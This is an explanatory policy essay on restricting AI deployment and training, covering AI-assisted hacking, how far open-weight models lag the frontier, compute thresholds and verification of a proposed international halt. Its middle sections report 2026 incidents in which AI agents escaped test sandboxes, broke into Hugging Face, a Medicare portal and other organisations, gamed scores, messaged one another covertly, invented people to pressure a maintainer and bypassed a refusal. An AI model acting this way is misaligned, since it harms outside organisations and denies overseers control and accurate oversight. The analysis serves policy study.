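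Outside experts questioned how much the AI had contributed. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, said that the techniques were all "off-the-shelf" and that existing tools could detect them. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, asked which tasks AI had accelerated and which the hackers could have done with standard tools. Her question is about the last term of the multiplication, the chance that the model makes the difference, and Anthropic didn't answer it in its report.

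Beaumont also complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that other organisations use to tell whether the same attackers have reached them. The University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* makes the same criticism. Klein replied that Anthropic shares these traces privately with other companies and researchers.

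Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would choose a closely watched American product. She said that in their place she would probably have built something in-house. She suspected that they wanted Anthropic to catch them, as a message to Washington. That is speculation, but her point about alternatives doesn't depend on it. If the group could have used a private model or hired ten more people, banning it from Claude made its work less convenient and somewhat slower.

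Anthropic's next big survey of misuse, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to CyberScoop, they include a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations and a group of Chinese undergraduates producing tools to exploit software flaws. Anthropic claims that AI has removed the skill advantage that state hackers once had over lone criminals. If so, deployment limits matter more than before, because more of the danger comes from people who depend on a company for their skill. But Anthropic can see only the use of its own models, so its reports can't show how many hackers run private, stolen or open-weight models.

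### Anyone who waits for an open-weight model

The bank robber can't train or steal a model, but he can download one. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that by June 2026, hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get around the safeguards of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. They could run it themselves, with no company to monitor or ban them.

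The restricted models are still better. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, measured how far open-weight models lag behind, using an index of general ability that combines many tests. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model then available and found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The average lag was four months. When Epoch AI applied a stricter rule, which required the open-weight model to have the higher estimated score, the average was six months.

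Epoch AI warns that both figures may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public tests. Leading companies also keep some of their best models unreleased, so the comparison leaves them out. *How far behind are open models*, a forum post that compares the two kinds of test, concludes that the gap is almost twice as large as public tests suggest. If that applied fully to Epoch AI's index, the average delay would be closer to eight months than four.

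For hacking, the main evidence is AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. It estimates that leading open-weight models are four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months for models released during most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models from four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, was five months behind.

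AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a restricted model that was almost seven months older. AISI treats this result as weaker evidence because it has fewer such networks than short tasks. The networks also have no defenders. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it made no special effort to improve their performance.

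| Measured by | Ability | Open-weight model | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Best available each day | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter rule |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Simulated network attack | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months |

Safeguards barely slowed these tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but AISI asked again until the model complied. A long attempt at the simulated attack also cost less with the open-weight models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 with the restricted models.

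The answer can depend heavily on the test, as with Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3. In August 2026, Z.ai reported that the model had strong hacking abilities, so it delayed publishing the weights by two weeks and gave selected security partners access first. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 beat leading restricted models from Anthropic and OpenAI on a test of finding known flaws. Yet Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page of research summaries, puts it six to seven months behind on an index of hacking ability. The index is probably the better guide, because a developer can train a model to excel at one test more easily than at many.

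### What a few months can buy

In the previous section's invented example, public release of the flaw-finder led to 0.1 expected misuses a year. Suppose a deployment limit prevents nearly all of these, but only until a comparable open-weight model appears. If that takes four to seven months, the limit prevents about 0.03 to 0.06 misuses in total. After that, it achieves almost nothing, because the robber can use the open-weight model instead.

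Suppose defenders use those months to repair systems, and their repairs stop half of all later attacks. The repairs then prevent 0.05 misuses every year, so within about a year they will probably have prevented as many as the limit did directly. Most of the value of a short delay therefore depends on how well defenders use it.

Defenders need the restricted model to make full use of the time before attackers get a similar one, which is a reason to prefer structured access to complete withholding. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had early access to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding software flaws. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that Firefox 150 included fixes for 271 vulnerabilities found with the model. An earlier search with a less capable model had led to fixes for 22. Attackers who later get a similar model will find those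 271 vulnerabilities already fixed, at least in up-to-date copies of the browser.

A published fix may put users who haven't installed it in more danger, because it shows attackers where the flaw was. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox fixes, and it built working attacks from 8 of them. It also built 8 attacks from 21 fixes to the core of Windows, each of which gave an ordinary user complete control of the machine. This took hours instead of weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026).

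Open-weight models can now do some of this too. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox fixes into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Mozilla had published the fixes but had not yet sent them to users. So defenders have to write and install fixes before attackers can use an equally capable model.

The next delay could be longer than four to seven months. AISI warns that its measurements don't predict whether open-weight models will match the large jumps in ability it saw in Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, so open-weight developers that kept to their old pace would need about seven extra months to catch up. Restricting the most capable models might also slow these developers, to the extent that they rely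 on distillation.

Restrictions become harder to maintain over time because development gets cheaper. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing for GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, cost at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later, another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computation than GPT-3. To control every model above a fixed level of ability, a government would have to supervise more and more developers, eventually perhaps including private individuals. Bernardi and colleagues consider that impractical and undesirable. They think a rule covering only the most capable models at any given time could remain workable for longer, but it would let older abilities spread.

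They therefore want governments and companies to put more effort into adaptation, which means reducing the harm an AI ability can do once people have it. They compare this to climate policy, in which countries cut emissions and also prepare for the warming that happens anyway. Their suggestions for dealing with attacks on power grids and other essential systems include better detection of intruders, AI tools for defenders, spare capacity and plans for rapid repair.

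Adaptation works against all the groups that deployment limits miss. Once a bank has fixed a flaw in its payment system, a dishonest engineer, a thief with stolen weights and a foreign spy can no longer exploit it. Open-weight models can also help with defence. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more.

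Papadatos, a critic in the same article, calls this overstated. He points out that a hospital can't change its tactics within a week, as a ransomware gang can. A few months may be enough for a browser company with skilled engineers and automatic updates, but a hospital with old equipment might need years. Biological and chemical defences could take even longer, since a software update can't protect people from a virus. AISI says that its hacking figures can't be used to estimate the delay for other abilities, so we can't assume that those defenders will have even four to seven months.

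## At which stages can an AI accident happen?

An AI accident can happen at any stage in which a model acts on real computers, from reinforcement learning, when the model first gets tools, through testing, internal deployment and release. In 2026, AI companies and governments disclosed a series of accidents that happened during training and testing. Limits on deployment would not have prevented these, but they do reduce accidents that become likely only once many people use a model.

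### Why testing before release is not enough

In January 2025, METR argued that AI safety policies focused on the wrong stage. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and METR had put most of their effort into testing models before public release. Makers of ordinary products also test before release. Carmakers crash-test cars, toy companies check for parts that could choke a child, and drug companies run clinical trials. Customers are the people most at risk from these products, so testing shortly before the first sale is early enough to protect them.

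A powerful AI model can also endanger people who never use it, merely because a company possesses it or runs it internally. METR described three ways this could happen. Two of them, theft of the weights and misuse by employees, are forms of misuse, which the previous section covered. The third is an accident, in which an AI agent (a model that carries out long tasks by itself, using tools) pursues a goal nobody gave it. METR thought such an agent might sabotage research, copy its own weights out of the company or win over human supporters, and might do so while its developers were still training it.

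A test just before release comes too late to prevent any of this. METR compared AI developers to dangerous-pathogen labs and nuclear technology developers, which have to take strong precautions long before they deploy anything. It wanted AI companies to test models earlier, monitor them during internal use, forecast a model's abilities before training it, and avoid building one they could not handle.

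METR accepted that tests before release prevent many harms, such as customers using a model for cybercrime. It did not want companies to stop testing, but said the tests are not enough. It gave no example of an accident inside a company, so in early 2025 that part of its argument was a prediction. METR also described the tests as coming too late, and did not discuss whether the tests themselves could be dangerous. Most of the accidents disclosed in 2026 happened during tests.

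### The incidents of 2026

The most serious accident began in OpenAI's training runs. By July 2026, the company was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws. Its engineers had tried to isolate the models from the internet and from one another, but the models got around both barriers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of what followed to a research model the company did not intend to release. Agents running this model searched the internet for the answers to the test and inferred that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, might have them.

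Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one, according to OpenAI's technical report. They obtained credentials for other systems and downloaded four private collections of code. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, copied a small amount of private data into a public dataset. On the way to Hugging Face's servers, the agents had taken over an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company.

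Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had been attacked. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about the company's own systems on 19 July, and its investigators connected the two events the next day, nine days after the break-in. By then the agents had also gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters.

OpenAI could have noticed much earlier. On 13 May, an agent in a training run needed a missing file and used a Hugging Face user's exposed credential to look for it. By the end of May, agents in training had reached the internet without permission and were leaving each other messages, and one internal team had seen some of this. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about a test, but the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. The agents' activity took down a shared service on 4 July. OpenAI repaired it and resumed the tests on 7 July, and the agents reached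 the internet again the next day.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. Most of the evidence about them comes from OpenAI. METR and Redwood Research, another research group, published a 91-page independent analysis, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. The two groups could therefore check the account of the break-in better than that of the earlier training runs.

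The attack prompted Anthropic to review its records of 141,006 test runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. In six of these runs, the model had broken into a real organisation's systems, and three organisations were affected in total. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) dates the earliest break-in to April. Anthropic found the break-ins on 23 and 24 July, so the earliest had gone unnoticed for roughly three months. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed anything either.

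Claude Opus 4.7 did the worst damage. It took credentials from one organisation and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that stayed public for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its systems. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into another company's application.

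Days later, AISI discovered an accident in its own tests. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 attempts by seven models at a hacking exercise. In ten of them, an agent acted against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these 19 actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

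AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and ended all the runs within about an hour. It found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

By these figures, Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in nine of its 43 runs at AISI, or about one in five. Anthropic's rate was one run in 23,500. Neither rate is a good estimate of how likely the next test is to go wrong. AISI had set a hard hacking task and deliberately connected the agents to the internet, whereas Anthropic counted every run in which a connection might have been possible. Later agents at AISI also found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left, so the ten runs were not independent failures.

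OpenAI was also searching its past runs and found a break-in from June. An agent was researching medical spending in Australia during what TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* describes as an internal evaluation. On 18 June, it broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, after the portal blocked its access to some information. The agent read internal files and wrote a small test file to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records. Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

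OpenAI found the break-in on 11 August, after 54 days, and took another 30 days to tell Australia. It sent its warning to a mailbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff first saw it about 36 hours later, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The government's systems had not detected the break-in. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) says this may be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. Nobody had asked the agent to hack anything, so this kind of accident can happen without a hacking exercise.

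The incident of 20 September also began with an ordinary search task, this time during training. The agent was supposed to have access only to a stored copy of the web. When its searches failed, it found a gap in OpenAI's network controls and sent questions to a public chatbot. Rediff's *OpenAI Halts AI Model Training Over Internet Access Breach* (2026) calls this incident less severe than the earlier ones, and there are no reports of damage.

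Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that an alert came within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed. Staff stopped the run by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI then paused other work on its most capable models and abandoned this one.

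OpenAI added that its scoring system had already correctly penalised the behaviour. But reinforcement learning can penalise an action only after the model has tried it, so even a perfect scoring system would not stop a model from doing something harmful the first few times. The developer has to rely on the sandbox to contain those attempts. This is probably the best reason to expect accidents during training.

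Internal deployment has produced failures too. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed new kinds of failure that pre-deployment tests had missed. The company suspended access and used what it learned to write new tests.

| Incident | Stage | Known damage | Discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal, June | Testing | Access to internal files, but no sign of access to patients' records | OpenAI's review of old runs, after 54 days |
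| Hugging Face, July | Testing, after warnings in training | Loss of credentials, private code and some private data | Hugging Face first; OpenAI identified its own agents after 9 days |
| Anthropic's three organisations, from April | Testing | Loss of credentials, access to live data, malicious software on 15 systems | Anthropic's review of old runs, after roughly 3 months for the earliest |
| AISI's 122 runs, July | Testing | None found | AISI's security alert, after up to 3 days |
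| OpenAI's training run, 20 September | Training | None reported | OpenAI's monitoring, within 15 minutes |

The damage in these cases was far from catastrophic, but they confirm METR's central point that a model can harm outsiders before any customer has it. We can't tell from them how common such accidents are, because Anthropic and OpenAI found the oldest ones only when they went looking in response to the attack on Hugging Face, and other developers may never have searched their records.

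### Did the models fail, or the people testing them?

Anthropic believes its incidents were closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. Claude's task was to break into other machines and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told Claude that the exercise was a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that provided the test environment. A model that attacked a real company in these circumstances might have believed what its developers had told it, which would be a mistake rather than misalignment in the terms Shah and colleagues use.

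This explanation fits some runs better than others. Opus 4.7 attacked the same organisation in four runs. Each time, it eventually recognised that the system was real and carried on. In two of those runs, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Mythos 5 wrote early on that publishing its package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed 2026. Both models had enough information to work out that they were attacking outsiders, which Shah and colleagues count as knowing.

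The internal research model had the same kind of false instructions, but it stopped by itself when it identified its target as real. So the faulty set-up did not force the others to continue. Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from a comparison of three uncontrolled incidents. The company has an obvious interest in the milder interpretation, and it was arranging for METR to review the transcripts.

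OpenAI's models bear more of the responsibility for the attack on Hugging Face, since they had to defeat a series of barriers to reach it. One agent noted that their actions were "arguably unauthorized", but treated reaching the goal as more important. OpenAI identifies four patterns of misalignment behind the attack: the agents cheated to get a better score, kept trying when a task seemed impossible, communicated without permission and adopted goals from one another. Training had encouraged the cheating. During one run that contributed to the research model, the agents increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools, and the scoring reinforced this behavior.

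OpenAI's staff had also given the agents tasks that might be impossible to complete honestly. The company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and those 198 account for 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other during the attack. Most agents had already cheated to get the piece of information that the test asked for. They continued because they had read online that the scoring also checked how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the attack did not improve their scores.

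OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had also deliberately switched off the filters that normally block hacking attempts, to measure what the models could do without them. After the incident, OpenAI repeated the test with the instructions and surrounding software that it uses for ChatGPT, and found that these could reduce the models' tendency to compromise its systems more than 100-fold. Anthropic says its normal safeguards would have blocked what Claude did. But these safeguards suppress a tendency that the model still has, and developers can't rely on them during tests that require turning them off.

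The causes are the most mixed in AISI's case. AISI gave the agents internet access so they could download tools. It had judged this risk acceptable with earlier models and did not reconsider it quickly enough. It also never told the agents to leave real people alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the exercise within the rules. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed for the intended solution, and nobody had told them to deceive anyone. AISI is still unsure when the agents understood they were dealing with real people.

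Task design is harder to blame for the Medicare break-in or the incident of 20 September, because neither task involved hacking. The Medicare agent lacked the usual safeguards, but it was looking up health statistics, and when it was refused, it bypassed the refusal. If capable agents typically respond to obstacles this way, better-designed hacking tests would remove only some of the danger.

In most of these cases, either a better-behaved model or a better isolated and monitored test would have prevented the harm. A developer can't know in advance which will fail, so it makes sense to improve both. Neither improvement involves customers, so these accidents belong with restrictions on training, including conditions on how developers run their tests. A law that only required more testing before release could make these accidents more frequent, because developers would run unprotected models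 more often.

### Are accidents before release easier to control?

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that if an AI system is going to fail, it is better for it to fail before deployment, because the developers have more control over it then. They can stop the model, study what went wrong and decide never to release it.

Some events of 2026 support him. AISI ended its runs within an hour of the alert. By 23 July, OpenAI had stopped all work with the family of research models behind most of the attack on Hugging Face and had locked away their weights. Failures during OpenAI's internal use of its long-running model also led to better tests before the public was exposed to those failures.

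But developers can use this control only if they know that something is wrong. OpenAI took 54 days to discover that an agent had broken into the Medicare portal, and Anthropic took about three months to discover its earliest incident. After release, customers and outside researchers can notice strange behaviour and complain, whereas the victims of a secret model may not know that the model exists. Hugging Face, for example, knew that it had been attacked, but not that the attacker was a model OpenAI had never announced.

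A company has more control over a model before release in the sense that it can switch the model off more easily. But it often has less control in another sense, because it runs the model with fewer safeguards, since many safeguards exist to protect the released version. The 100-fold reduction that OpenAI measured gives some idea of how large the difference can be. Carlsmith's argument would be stronger if companies kept more of those safeguards on and monitored tests as they ran.

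An accident could also end the developer's control of an agent, if the agent copied its weights to computers the developer can't switch off. Anthropic found no sign that Claude had tried to do this in any of the company's incidents. If a future model succeeded, it would matter little that the failure had begun before release.

Carlsmith compares the same failure at two times and prefers the earlier, rather than comparing restrictions on deployment with restrictions on training. A company gets the benefit of earlier failures if it delays deployment to look for them in the laboratory. But the delay doesn't make the laboratory any safer, and a more capable model could do much more damage there than the models of 2026 did. So his argument is a good reason to look for failures early, but it gives little reason to leave training and testing unrestricted.

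### Which accidents grow with release?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor treat accidents mainly as a problem for the organisations that deploy AI, which they say have much of the control over them. A hospital that buys a model, for example, decides whether it may only draft letters or may also change prescriptions, and whether a doctor checks the result. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to give AI important tasks only after it has proved reliable at less important ones. If they are right, the same model can be safe in one workplace and dangerous in another, and restricting training would be a clumsy way to prevent accidents.

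Their view works well for accidents that harm a deployer or its customers. It works less well for Hugging Face and Medicare, which had not given OpenAI's agents any task or permission. One could reply that OpenAI was acting as its own deployer, because it decided what the agents could reach. In that case, the principle still holds, but the developer is responsible for accidents before release, and a rule that begins with the first outside customer doesn't cover them.

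Release makes accidents more frequent partly because the model is run many more times. Suppose a company runs an unprotected model 10,000 times in tests, and one run in 1,000 ends in an action nobody authorised, which gives ten accidents. Suppose the safeguards added for release then cut the rate 100-fold, to one in 100,000, and customers run the model 10 million times a month. They can expect 100 accidents a month. The numbers are invented, and OpenAI measured its 100-fold reduction on a hacking test, so it may not apply to ordinary work. But to keep the number of accidents constant, the company would have to cut the accident rate by the same factor as the number of runs grew.

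Copies of a model can also make the same mistake at the same time. A thousand copies are likely to misread an instruction in the same way, whereas when one employee misreads it, a colleague may notice. Copies might also lead each other astray, as OpenAI's agents did when they shared discoveries and adopted one another's goals. At AISI, one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents used what it left. Agents working for different customers could in principle do the same on any public website, although AISI has seen no clear indication of similar activity outside tests.

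Permissions also grow with release. In a test, the developer decides what the model can reach, though developers sometimes get this wrong. After release, customers decide, often without thinking much about what the model could do. An agent that misunderstands a request to tidy up a folder can do no harm in an empty sandbox. If a customer has given it access to the only copy of a company's accounts, the same misunderstanding could be very expensive, and the agent would not have to break through any barrier to cause the damage.

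Customers also put models in situations the developer never imagined. Suppose a model deletes important files in one situation out of a million. A developer that tests 10,000 situations has only about a 1% chance of seeing this. If customers use the model 10 million times a month, it will happen about ten times a month. More testing helps, but no developer can reproduce every request that millions of people will make, or every old and badly documented computer system the model will run on.

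Deployment limits reduce all of these accidents. In the example with 100 accidents a month, admitting only one customer in 1,000 would reduce the expected number to one every ten months, if those customers used the model the same way as everyone else. The company could fix the problems they reported before admitting more. It could also begin by letting the model read files but not delete them, or by requiring a person to approve any payment. A slow release has a safety drawback, because rare failures take longer to appear, but fewer people are harmed when one does.

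Vetting customers for honest intentions helps prevent misuse, but an honest bank can still have a serious accident if it connects a less restricted model to its payment system. To prevent that, the AI company would also need to ask how carefully the bank limits the model's permissions, whether anyone monitors what the model does, and how quickly someone could stop it. These questions can't replace vetting for misuse, because a customer with bad intentions might have good answers to all three.

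## How can training be restricted, and which accidents does that prevent?

Governments and companies can restrict training by limiting its scale or by setting conditions on how it happens. A limit on scale stops developers from training models above a certain size or ability, so the engineers in the earlier example would have had no flaw-finder to test. Conditions allow training only with stated safeguards, such as a sealed network and someone ready to stop the run. These safeguards would have made the break-in less likely, or helped the engineers stop it sooner, but could not have ruled it out.

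### How a compute threshold works

To limit scale, a regulator needs something to measure. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, argue against measuring danger directly, because tests for dangerous abilities miss failures nobody has thought of. They prefer a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a rule applies. They accept that computation is only an indirect sign of risk, but an inspector can check it, and a regulator can apply the rule before the model has any abilities to test. Some laws already use such thresholds.

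The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation. For pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, a standard rule of thumb gives the total:

training computation in FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, mostly the weights, and a token is a word or part of a word. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on one token. To make a prediction, the computer multiplies each parameter by another number and adds the result to a running total, which is two operations. Calculating how to adjust the parameters then takes about four more. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so only that fraction counts.

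Pretraining a model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10¹¹ × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If a government had set a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, the developer would know before starting that the rule applied. The developer could also avoid the rule by using 16.6 trillion tokens instead, which would probably make the model only slightly less capable.

### Why a fixed threshold weakens

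Researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. Suppose training becomes three times as efficient every year. A model that needs 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train today would need 4 × 10²⁴ next year and 1.3 × 10²⁴ the year after. After about two months of steady progress, a developer could train it without crossing the 10²⁵ threshold. Any steady gain in efficiency would eventually have the same effect.

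Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that a panel of experts regularly revise the threshold. The panel could use broad tests of ability and lower the threshold whenever a model reached a known level with less computation than earlier models needed. This seems workable, but the panel would lower the threshold only after somebody had trained the more efficient model, and others might copy the method before the panel met. A falling threshold would also cover more developers each year. Bernardi and colleagues saw the same difficulty in trying to control every model above a fixed ability.

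A regulator can count the computation used in reinforcement learning, but the formula above doesn't include it, and the same amount of computation may add much more ability in reinforcement learning than in pretraining. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi looks at figures that OpenAI published in November 2026 on how well its models predict text. The figures differ little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from training after pretraining and from the move to models that reason step by step. The figures don't show how much computation OpenAI used, but they suggest that a rule covering only pretraining would have missed most of the improvement. Such a rule would matter more now, because OpenAI's pretraining has improved considerably since GPT-5.3.

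A training threshold doesn't count any of the computation a model uses after training. A finished model can often solve harder problems if it writes out more reasoning or makes more attempts. Producing one token takes about two operations per parameter, so the model in the example needs about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. A million tokens of reasoning take 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, about one sixty-millionth of what its pretraining took. Its owner could use a hundred times as much computation on an important problem, such as breaking into a bank, without changing the training total.

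OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed measuring the result of pretraining instead of the computation used. His measure is perplexity, which is how uncertain a model is about the next token in text it hasn't seen before. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, and a lower score means better predictions. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and reports that OpenAI saw "transformative" abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics below 0.8. If these are natural logarithms, a score of 0.99 is equivalent to choosing between about 2.7 equally likely tokens, and 0.8 to choosing between about 2.2. This small difference evidently matters a lot, but Pachocki says it wasn't obvious in advance which abilities would appear at which score.

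Pachocki wants developers to agree not to pass a certain level, judged by perplexity and other measurements, until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. This limit would still apply as pretraining becomes more efficient, because a better method lowers perplexity just as a bigger run does. Developers can also measure perplexity during pretraining and stop at the agreed level.

But according to Mint's *Explained*, Pachocki admits that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases a model's abilities without improving its perplexity. He also says that scores are hard to compare between companies because they train and test their models on different text. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published scores, which come from its internal code. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* adds that Pachocki gave neither a first limit nor a date. For now, perplexity looks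 useful as a second measurement, but a regulator would still need to count computation.

### The agreement proposed by MIRI researchers

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out a limit on the scale of training in unusual detail, including treaty text. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity. They define superintelligence as AI that is much smarter than people at every kind of thinking. They want to postpone it until developers know how to build it safely, which they say could take decades.

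The United States and China would lead a coalition, because most frontier development happens in those two countries. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but didn't enforce the limit elsewhere, developers in other countries would probably catch up in a couple of years.

The agreement would prohibit any new training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would need the coalition's approval and would have to accept monitoring. Smaller runs would require neither. People could keep using existing AI systems.

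The upper threshold is low by present standards. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from China, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and that OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. Both exceed the threshold, so nobody would be allowed to train them again. The 1.2 × 10²⁵ model in the earlier example would be twelve times the limit. They chose a low number because nobody knows how much computation would produce a dangerous model, and they think setting the threshold too high would be far worse than setting it too low.

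Even this threshold would not be enough by itself. If training efficiency tripled every year, a developer could match DeepSeek-R1 with 10²⁴ FLOP after about 15 months. The agreement would therefore also prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence, such as work on better training algorithms, and research that would make the agreement harder to verify. These prohibitions, which Scher and colleagues call narrow, seem much harder to enforce than the limit on computation, because a researcher can work on an algorithm with far fewer chips than a frontier training run needs.

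To stop secret training runs, the coalition would find existing AI chips, track new ones and monitor how their owners used them. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second in a number format commonly used for training. At half that speed, 16 of them would need about four years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, but only about two weeks to reach 10²². The chip limit would therefore strongly hinder the runs that the agreement prohibits but only weakly hinder those that require approval.

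Scher and colleagues believe that the agreement would have been technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence if governments had adopted it in November 2025. They acknowledge that later advances could make it less effective, that the political will to adopt it does not exist, and that most dangerous technologies don't call for a ban. Their argument for this one depends on their beliefs that AI companies are not on course to solve misalignment before they build superintelligence, and that even a 10% chance of human extinction is unacceptable. People who think developers can solve misalignment as they go have much less reason to accept such a strict limit.

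The agreement would prevent accidents with models that companies had not yet trained. If governments had enforced it from November 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic probably could not have produced the models behind the accidents of July 2026. But it would do little to prevent accidents with models already in use, which companies could still connect to more computers.

### How could anyone check?

Governments are unlikely to keep to such an agreement unless they can tell whether their rivals are keeping to it. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists 35 measures that governments might need for a halt, and grades how ready the technology for each one is. It grades 15 as "high" (there is no technological obstacle), 12 as "medium" (the measure still needs significant work) and 8 as "low" (there isn't even a working prototype). The table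 gives a selection.

| Measure | Technological readiness |
|---|---|
| Track shipments of AI chips | High |
| Inspect data centres periodically | High |
| Limit the release of open-weight models | High |
| Gather AI chips into declared data centres | Medium |
| Make chips that can run models but not train them efficiently | Medium |
| Monitor researchers' computers and activities | Medium |
| Build usage limits into the chips themselves | Low |
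| Monitor or restrict consumer computers | Low |

The grades don't measure political acceptability. Barnett and colleagues give high grades to espionage and to tracking the location and employer of important researchers, which governments already know how to do but many people would resent. They describe all the grades as preliminary estimates.

Barnett and colleagues also distinguish between restricting training, post-training (later training, such as reinforcement learning) and inference (running a finished model). Chip tracking helps with all three, but a threshold on training computation helps mainly with training. They say limits on training matter less once someone has trained a dangerous model, because governments then have to control who runs it and on what hardware. This would probably require more intrusive monitoring, since running a model takes far less computation than training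 it.

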